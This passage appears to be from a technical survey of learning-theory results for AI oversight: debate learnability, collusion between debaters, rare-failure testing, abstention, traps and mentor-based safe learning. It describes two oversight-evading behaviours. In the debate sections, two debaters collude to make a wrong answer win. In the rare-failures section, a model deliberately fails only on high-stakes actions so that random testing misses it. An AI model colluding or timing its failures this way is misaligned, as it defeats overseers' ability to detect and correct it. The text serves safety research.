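These theorems are about how well the debaters can play, and not about how they learn to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study the learning problem. They model the judge as a verifier, a fixed rule that turns a question and a transcript into a ruling of yes or no. The debaters know a class V of possible verifiers but not which of them is the real one. Each round has four steps:

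1. The environment poses a question, which an adversary may choose.
2. One debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer.
3. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, take turns to give n arguments each, from a finite set.
4. The verifier rules on the transcript, and both debaters see the ruling.

An answer is correct if the Proposer can force a favourable ruling for it, whatever the Responder says. By definition, a verifier gives every question exactly one correct answer. The debaters make a mistake when the Proposer predicts the other answer.

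Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. The judge may rule "yes" only because the Responder missed the reply that would have led to "no", so the debaters can't be sure which of their predictions were wrong, and may make many mistakes before they find out.

### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues first consider cooperative debaters, who act as a single learner and try to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose the same question comes up every round, and there are 20 possible arguments. One possible verifier always rules "no". The other 20 each have a different decisive argument, and rule "yes" if either debater uses it and "no" otherwise. If there is a decisive argument, the correct answer is "yes", because the Proposer can use it.

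Each debater gives one argument per round, so it takes ten rounds to try all 20. If the first nine rulings are all "no", two arguments are still untried and either answer could be correct. By then the debaters have predicted one of the two answers at least five times, and if that answer is wrong, they have made at least five mistakes. They can avoid making more than five by alternating between the two answers until they know which is correct. If someone told them the correct answer after the first round, they would make at most one mistake.

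The debate learning dimension generalizes this count using a tree that represents a plan for the environment. Each node holds a ruling and the next question, and each branch from it is a prediction and full transcript that the debaters could produce. For every path, at least one verifier in V must agree with all the rulings along it.

A hypothesis h is a complete list of correct answers. For a path q, let m(h, q) be the number of predictions on it that are mistakes if h is true. Then

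DLdim(V) = sup over trees, min over paths q, max over hypotheses h that fit q, of m(h, q).

We take the minimum because the debaters choose the path, and the maximum because the environment can choose the true hypothesis at the end. In the example, the dimension is 5.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes that deterministic cooperative debaters can guarantee. They cannot guarantee fewer, because the environment can follow the deepest tree and then pick the hypothesis under which they made the most mistakes. The debaters achieve this number by choosing, in each round, the prediction and arguments that minimize the worst possible final count of mistakes. For each hypothesis, the count includes the mistakes they have already made if that hypothesis is true. This worst case starts no higher than the dimension, and the debaters' choices keep it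 from rising.

Like the alignment dimension for reward functions, this dimension is finite exactly when the class is learnable, in this case by deterministic debaters. The lower bound also holds when the debaters compete, because any two deterministic debaters together form one deterministic learner. The theorem does not bound the learner's computation. With 20 arguments and two answers, each node has 800 branches, and a debate in ordinary language would have far more.

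### Rivals who minimize losses or regrets

Debaters are usually rivals. The Proposer's loss L_P is the number of rounds in which the ruling goes against the Proposer's prediction, and the Responder's loss L_R is the number in which the ruling matches that prediction, so L_P + L_R = T after T rounds.

Lechner and colleagues give an example in which minimizing these losses does not lead to learning. There is one question, and each debater has two possible arguments, 0 and 1. One argument is strong and the other is weak. If the Proposer uses the strong one, the verifier rules for the correct answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer uses the weak one, the verifier rules "no" when the Responder argues 0 and "yes" when the Responder argues 1. The debaters don't know which answer is correct or which argument is strong, so the Proposer has four options.

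The Proposer picks one of the four at random, keeps it until it loses, and then switches at random to one it has not tried. This strategy is optimal against the worst possible opponent. For the Responder, every strategy, including always conceding, has the same worst-case loss, T, because the Proposer might choose the correct answer and the strong argument in every round.

With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder concedes, the Proposer wins every round and so never changes its answer. On average, the Proposer is therefore wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds, although it loses at most 1.5 of them. The actual share is about a third, because the Proposer may also start with the wrong answer and the strong argument, lose once, and then switch to the weak argument for the same answer, which adds 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12.

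Regret, which here counts lost debates instead of lost reward, fixes the problem in this example. A round is irrefutable if the Proposer predicts the correct answer and supports it with arguments that no reply can defeat, and U is the number of such rounds. The Responder cannot win them, so its regret is R_R = L_R − U. The Proposer could have won every round if it had known the verifier, so its regret R_P equals its loss L_P.

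The sum of the two regrets bounds the number of mistakes M. There are no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so M ≤ T − U. Since T = L_P + L_R,

M ≤ L_P + L_R − U = R_P + R_R.

In the example, a Responder that always argues for the opposite answer has no regret. Three of the Proposer's four options lose against it, and the Proposer finds the fourth after (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 losses on average. The inequality then gives at most 1.5 mistakes on average. The exact average is 1, because one of the losing options is the correct answer with the weak argument, which loses the debate but doesn't count as a mistake.

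The choice between loss and regret may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In the example, each round is either refutable or irrefutable before the Responder speaks, so the reply that minimizes the Responder's loss in that round also minimizes its regret. A Responder trained to win as many debates as possible would learn to refute the Proposer. Conceding is optimal only because every Responder has the same worst-case loss.

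### When opponents fail

Minimizing regret can also fail. In another example, the verifier always rules for the correct answer on one special question, whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, all with the correct answer "no". To force a ruling of "no" on an ordinary question, the Proposer has to choose the right one of two arguments, and which one is right varies unpredictably between questions.

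Cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer "no" to every ordinary question and, after the special question has come up once, repeat the ruling they saw. If every round brings a new ordinary question, a Proposer facing an opponent has to guess the right argument and loses half the time, even if it always answers correctly. No Proposer can therefore guarantee a regret below T/2. A Proposer that tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up has a regret of at most T/2, so it counts as optimal, even though it is wrong half the time if the special question comes up in every round.

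Lechner and colleagues describe learning in such cases as impossible for adversarial debaters, but they prove only that minimizing worst-case regret does not guarantee learning. Adversarial debaters can still learn in this example. A Proposer that guesses the argument on ordinary questions and repeats the earlier ruling on the special one has the same worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake.

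### Wrong rulings

If up to k rulings can be wrong, the verifier in the example with 20 arguments might ignore the decisive argument the first k times someone uses it. The debaters then have to try every argument k + 1 times, which takes 10(k + 1) rounds, and they may be wrong in half of these. With ten wrong rulings, the limit they can guarantee on their mistakes rises from 5 to 55.

Lechner and colleagues prove that for every dimension d, some class of verifiers forces even randomized learners to make on the order of kd mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes, plus a term of order √(kL) + L, where L is the Littlestone dimension. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the learner's error rate therefore approaches 1%. In debate, the learner's error rate can stay several times higher than the judge's.

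Running 4k copies of the optimal learner gives an upper bound that matches up to a constant factor. In each round, the debaters predict the answer that most copies give. They then pick one copy at random, use its arguments, and give the ruling only to that copy. At most k copies receive a wrong ruling, and each of the others makes at most d mistakes in the rounds when it is picked. When the majority answer is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these have received only correct rulings. The chance of picking one of them is at least 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 4 · 4kd = 16kd. With d = 5 and wrong rulings in 1% of rounds, this bound allows mistakes in up to 80% of rounds.

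The verifier in the lower bound errs exactly when someone finds the decisive argument. Occasional random errors would do less harm, because the debaters could repeat a debate and see how the verifier usually rules. But enough random errors can also prevent learning. In another example, the same answer is correct for every question, and three of the four possible exchanges of arguments lead to the correct ruling. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past rulings make fewer than 9 mistakes in total on average, however long they continue. If the ruling is always wrong in a random third of the rounds, only 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2 of all rulings are correct, and the debaters can learn nothing about the answer from them. If it is always wrong in only a fifth of the rounds, 60% of all rulings are correct and the majority is still informative.

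People also make errors that asking them again does not reveal, such as falling for the same persuasive argument every time. The theorems about doubly-efficient debate cover a judge whose answers are random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

### Can the debaters be trusted to cooperate?

Debate is meant for systems whose honesty is in doubt. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the verifier trusts neither debater and relies on their rivalry, so it loses this protection if they cooperate. In the example with strong and weak arguments, two debaters who both want the wrong answer to win can easily arrange it. The Proposer uses the weak argument, and the Responder chooses the ruling they want. The correct answer is safe from this only if at least one debater tries to defend it.

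It is also unclear how developers would train debaters to cooperate in the intended sense. Cooperative debaters minimize the number of mistakes, but the verifier never reveals which predictions were mistakes, so this number cannot serve as a reward. Rewarding both debaters whenever the ruling agrees with the prediction would encourage the collusion just described. Winning, by contrast, can serve as a reward because developers can see who won each debate.

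Cooperation therefore looks more useful as a benchmark than as a training method. Lechner and colleagues, however, suggest that training pipelines with cooperating debaters might be promising. That could work if developers already have good reason to trust the debaters, for example when the aim is to find out how a panel of experts would rule after hearing the best arguments. A mixed approach might have the debaters explore together during training and face an independent opponent when the outcome matters, but the theorems do not cover this.

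### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would find approximate equilibria, as it had in Go. They also noted that it could fail if debaters learned to be honest, forgot how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer met any, and then lost to the next dishonest opponent.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, prove that in repeated games with fixed payoffs, the record of joint play approaches an equilibrium if both players have low regret. Low regret is hard to achieve when the number of possible statements, N, is large. With statements of 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and even a player who can always find the best response to the opponent's past play may have regret of order √N. Adding random noise to the payoffs before searching for a best response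 reduces regret to order √(T ln N) over T rounds. Leaving out constants, reaching an average regret of 0.05 then takes about 280,000 rounds.

This result assumes that the players can find a best response among all possible statements, which is much of what training is supposed to achieve. It also concerns the whole history of play, so the debaters at the end of training may not be at an equilibrium. And because it assumes fixed payoffs, it doesn't cover a stream of new questions with an unknown verifier.

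The kind of equilibrium also matters. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so Bob may have to learn a new one each time Alice changes hers. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does, and they argue that this makes training much more stable. But the debaters still have to discover that honesty is their best strategy, and the reward for it is a weak signal if a debate exposes a false claim only once in 880 runs.

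*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs in which a single AI system convinces the verifier without a second debater, so training does not have to balance two opponents. Li and colleagues note that these proofs need extra structure, such as a computation whose result does not change when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong.

Experiments with language models are more encouraging than the convergence theory. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a language model acts as the judge, debate training kept accuracy on new problems near its peak, while accuracy under the baseline declined as training continued. The absolute effect was small, and training two players stably required a learning rate four times lower. The win rate in self-play could stay steady before training had converged if both debaters were changing at the same speed, so the experimenters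 also tested each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent.

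## From a low average error to protection against rare failures

A PAC bound allows a learner to be wrong on a fraction ε of examples, and the theorem about prover-estimator debate also allows a fraction ε of failures. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that takes a million actions could make about a thousand errors. That many errors may be acceptable for recommending films, but not for setting drug doses.

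Testing can't easily show that a system's failure rate is very low. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million therefore takes (ln 20) × 10⁶, or about three million, error-free trials. If one error occurs, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7 million. Keeping the total chance of failure over a million actions below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 300 million error-free trials.

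These calculations treat failures as random. UK AISI's alignment team points out in its research agenda that a sufficiently advanced model might control when it fails. Suppose 100 of a million actions could do serious damage. Random errors at a rate of one in a thousand would include at least one of those 100 about 10% of the time. A model that deliberately failed on all 100 would have an error rate of one in ten thousand, well within a guarantee of one in a thousand. A random test of 3,000 actions, enough to show a rate below one in a thousand, would miss all 100 74% of the time.

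The error rate can also rise at deployment if users often make requests that were rare in the training data. And some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a database, are irreversible.

UK AISI asks whether a system can keep its error rate at ε during deployment, and whether developers can restrict what it can do in the cases where it still errs. It also asks whether regret can stay low when a system abstains. Its hardest question is whether regret can stay low when the environment contains irreversible traps and lies outside the learner's hypothesis class.

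### Why online learning guarantees only an average

Online-to-batch conversion turns a bound on mistakes into a bound on the error rate. The learner from the first section, which follows the majority of 1,000 candidate rules, makes at most 9 mistakes. We run it on T independent examples, keep the predictor it used in each round, and pick one of these T predictors at random. The predictor used in round t depends only on earlier examples, so its chance of a mistake in that round equals its error rate on new examples. The T error rates therefore add up to at most 9 on average, and the randomly chosen predictor has an expected error rate of at most 9/T, which is one in a thousand with 9,000 examples.

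The conversion assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If training continues during deployment, the original mistake bound applies directly, because it holds for any sequence of examples. But the learner then needs a correct label after every round, and the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. The remaining rules might agree for a million rounds before the majority is wrong on the most important question.

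UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect on its own. If each answer is wrong once in a thousand times, independently, a majority of five answers is wrong about once in 100 million times. Averaging doesn't help if the model gets the same questions wrong every time, or chooses when to fail. UK AISI also asks whether online training could use candidate actions instead of final ones. A mistake would then do no harm if someone noticed it before the system acted.

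### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds however the inputs change. The learner gets n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled ones from a deployment distribution Q, which can be anything. The learner must answer yes or no, or abstain. The true rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension d and stays the same at deployment.

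Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of all the deployment examples, ignoring disagreements where the learner already abstains.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

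When the algorithm stops, the learner answers at most a fraction ε of all the deployment examples wrongly. If it answered more of them wrongly, the true rule would have qualified in step 2. The error rate among the examples it answers can be much higher than ε if it abstains on most examples. Each repetition removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions.

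For example, suppose a response is acceptable if it is short enough, and the training data contain only acceptable responses under 100 words and unacceptable responses over 300 words. The learner picks a cutoff of 200, but any cutoff between 100 and 300 fits the data equally well. If 40% of the responses at deployment fall in this range, spread evenly, other cutoffs disagree with the learner's on many of them, so the learner abstains on nearly all of that 40%. If only 0.5% of responses fall in this range and ε is 1%, the learner answers them all and gets at most 0.5% of all responses wrong.

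No method can limit abstentions at deployment in general, because P and Q may have nothing in common. Goldwasser and colleagues instead limit the abstention rate on new examples from P to about d/(nε), so guaranteeing fewer errors means allowing more abstentions. Balancing the two limits makes each about √(d/n), and for some classes no learner can do better. With d = 10, a million examples of each kind and 99% confidence, their theorem guarantees at most 6.8% errors on Q and 3.4% abstentions on P. Reducing the errors to one in a million while abstaining on a tenth of P would take on the order of 100 million examples.

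The learner needs to see the unlabelled examples because an adversary who finds one input that h gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. A single copy may look ordinary, but the resulting cluster is suspicious. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that unlabelled examples are provably necessary.

The overseer has to label the training examples correctly. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of labels, both in training and at deployment, no method can guarantee that the error and abstention rates add up to less than about √η. With one wrong label in ten thousand, that limit is on the order of 1%.

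This theorem partly answers UK AISI's question about maintaining the error rate at deployment, but only for yes-or-no classification. It bounds regret only where abstaining does little harm, which excludes tasks such as steering a car on a motorway. Goldwasser and colleagues do not apply their method to preference learning or debate. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on "selective debate", in which the debate method could decline to answer some questions. It also notes that abstaining removes the hardest inputs from the training data, so the overseer may learn least about the most important cases.

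### Traps and an advisor who avoids them

A trap is a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has at least an even chance of falling into the trap in one of them, so its expected regret in that environment over T steps is at least about T/2.

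Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone regularly resets the agent. Others measure only how well an agent does from its current state, so an agent can count as successful even after it has done irreversible damage. Kosoy observes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

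Kosoy's agent can instead delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes the best long-term action with at least some fixed probability. The agent starts with N hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave, and discards those that become very improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action too; otherwise it delegates.

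If H is the number of steps that matter under the discount rate, total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). The agent can therefore become nearly optimal with an advisor who is safe but rarely skilful. But the constants are large. With 10 hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who makes the best choice a tenth of the time, the bound on regret per step doesn't fall below 1% until H is about 3 · 10¹⁵, even if we set an unspecified constant to 1. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the advisor stays safe in any state the agent reaches, including states that no person would have reached alone.

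### Asking a mentor for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the total chance of catastrophe instead of the average per step. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of all the μₜ. The agent never observes these chances and can only ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation.

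Access to a mentor does not by itself protect an agent from catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even when the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent in any other section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps spread evenly across them, and 1,000 questions, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of its guesses are wrong, it chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

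Two assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. Second, using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this second assumption local generalization.

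The agent runs an ordinary online learner that predicts the mentor's action. It asks for help unless the current situation is close to an earlier one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the action the learner now predicts. The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help limits the risk each one adds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this method. The table applies the paper's formulas, without constants, to situations that differ in one dimension, with L and the dimension of the policy class both set to 1.

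| Steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 330 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 3.2% |
| 10⁹ | 2,800 | 0.00003 | 0.09 | 0.6% |
| 10¹² | 21,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The number of mistakes grows, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than the number grows. The agent achieves this by asking for help at smaller distances when it has more steps ahead of it.

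The earlier paper left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions, and the sequel proves that it can. If the total chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone is δ, the resulting loss over T steps is at most δT, so the average loss per step goes to zero as δ does. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

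Over T steps in n dimensions, the agent asks for help on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of them. With ten dimensions, that is 53% of the first million steps, and the fraction doesn't fall to 1% until 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

The agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, so the mentor must already be safe. This guarantee suits a surgeon who supervises a robot better than a person who supervises a system they don't understand. Neither paper's agent learns from comparisons or debates. A debate could in principle take the mentor's place, but if one in a thousand of its verdicts were wrong, the agent would get about 32 wrong answers to the roughly 32,000 questions in the first row of the table, and it would learn to imitate them.

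### Predicting several possible outcomes

A learner can also express doubt by naming every outcome it considers possible. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies learners of this kind. Each hypothesis h gives a set h(x) of outcomes that could follow situation x, and the learner predicts a set α. If y is what happens and h* is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

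If y is missing from α, the learner was overconfident, and a system that acts only when every outcome in α is acceptable would take unforeseen risks. If α contains an outcome that h* rules out, the learner was underconfident, and the same system would be needlessly cautious.

Underconfidence is hard to detect. Suppose a machine has infinitely many buttons, one of which always works, while each of the others may work or fail on any press. The learner doesn't know which button is reliable. Predicting "either" for that button is a mistake every time, but no single press reveals it. Over N presses, the learner can predict "either" for each button until its first √N presses have all worked, then predict "works" until it fails, and "either" after that. This leads to at most √N mistakes on the reliable button. Each of the other buttons causes at most one mistake, and only after it has been pressed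 √N times, so there are at most √N of those too. For a million presses, the total is at most 2,000.

Kosoy proves that, with finitely many outcomes, the best achievable number of mistakes for any class is bounded by a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N. The constant is the ambiguous Littlestone dimension, which plays the same role as the ordinary Littlestone dimension but can be much larger. With 1,000 ordinary rules, a learner makes at most 9 mistakes, but with 1,000 ambiguous hypotheses it can be forced to make 999.

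These bounds also cover apple tasting, in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy translates any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same best mistake bound for deterministic learners. An overseer who learns whether an action was harmful only by inspecting it faces a similar problem. But the theorem limits the number of mistakes, not their severity, and Kosoy does not apply it to preference learning or debate. UK AISI asks whether the new dimension could predict how well deep networks generalize to unfamiliar inputs or resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

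### A truth outside the class, with traps

Kosoy's ambiguous learner assumes that the true hypothesis is in its class, and Kosoy reports that classical methods for dropping this assumption do not seem to work. A learner can have low regret within a class and still behave very poorly outside it. *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* describes a predictor that has low regret on every sequence a finite-state machine can produce, yet keeps guessing wrong on another sequence with an obvious partial pattern.

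Infra-Bayesianism tries to deal with this by using sets of probability distributions as hypotheses, so a hypothesis can describe one part of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified. In *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Appel and Kosoy give general regret bounds for such hypotheses, but don't address how much computation the learner needs. The bounds compare the learner's reward with the reward it could have secured in the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that neither theory has a good model of how to act where traps may exist.

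Methods that ask for help show why traps and a wrong hypothesis class are hard to handle together. Kosoy's delegating agent acts alone when all its remaining hypotheses agree that an action is safe, so it won't ask even if they are all wrong. Plaut and colleagues' agent would still ask in unfamiliar situations, because its distance test doesn't depend on the policy class. But if the best policy in its class disagreed with the mentor on 1% of a million steps, the agent could make 10,000 mistakes. If each added a risk of 0.001, the bound on the total risk would be 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.
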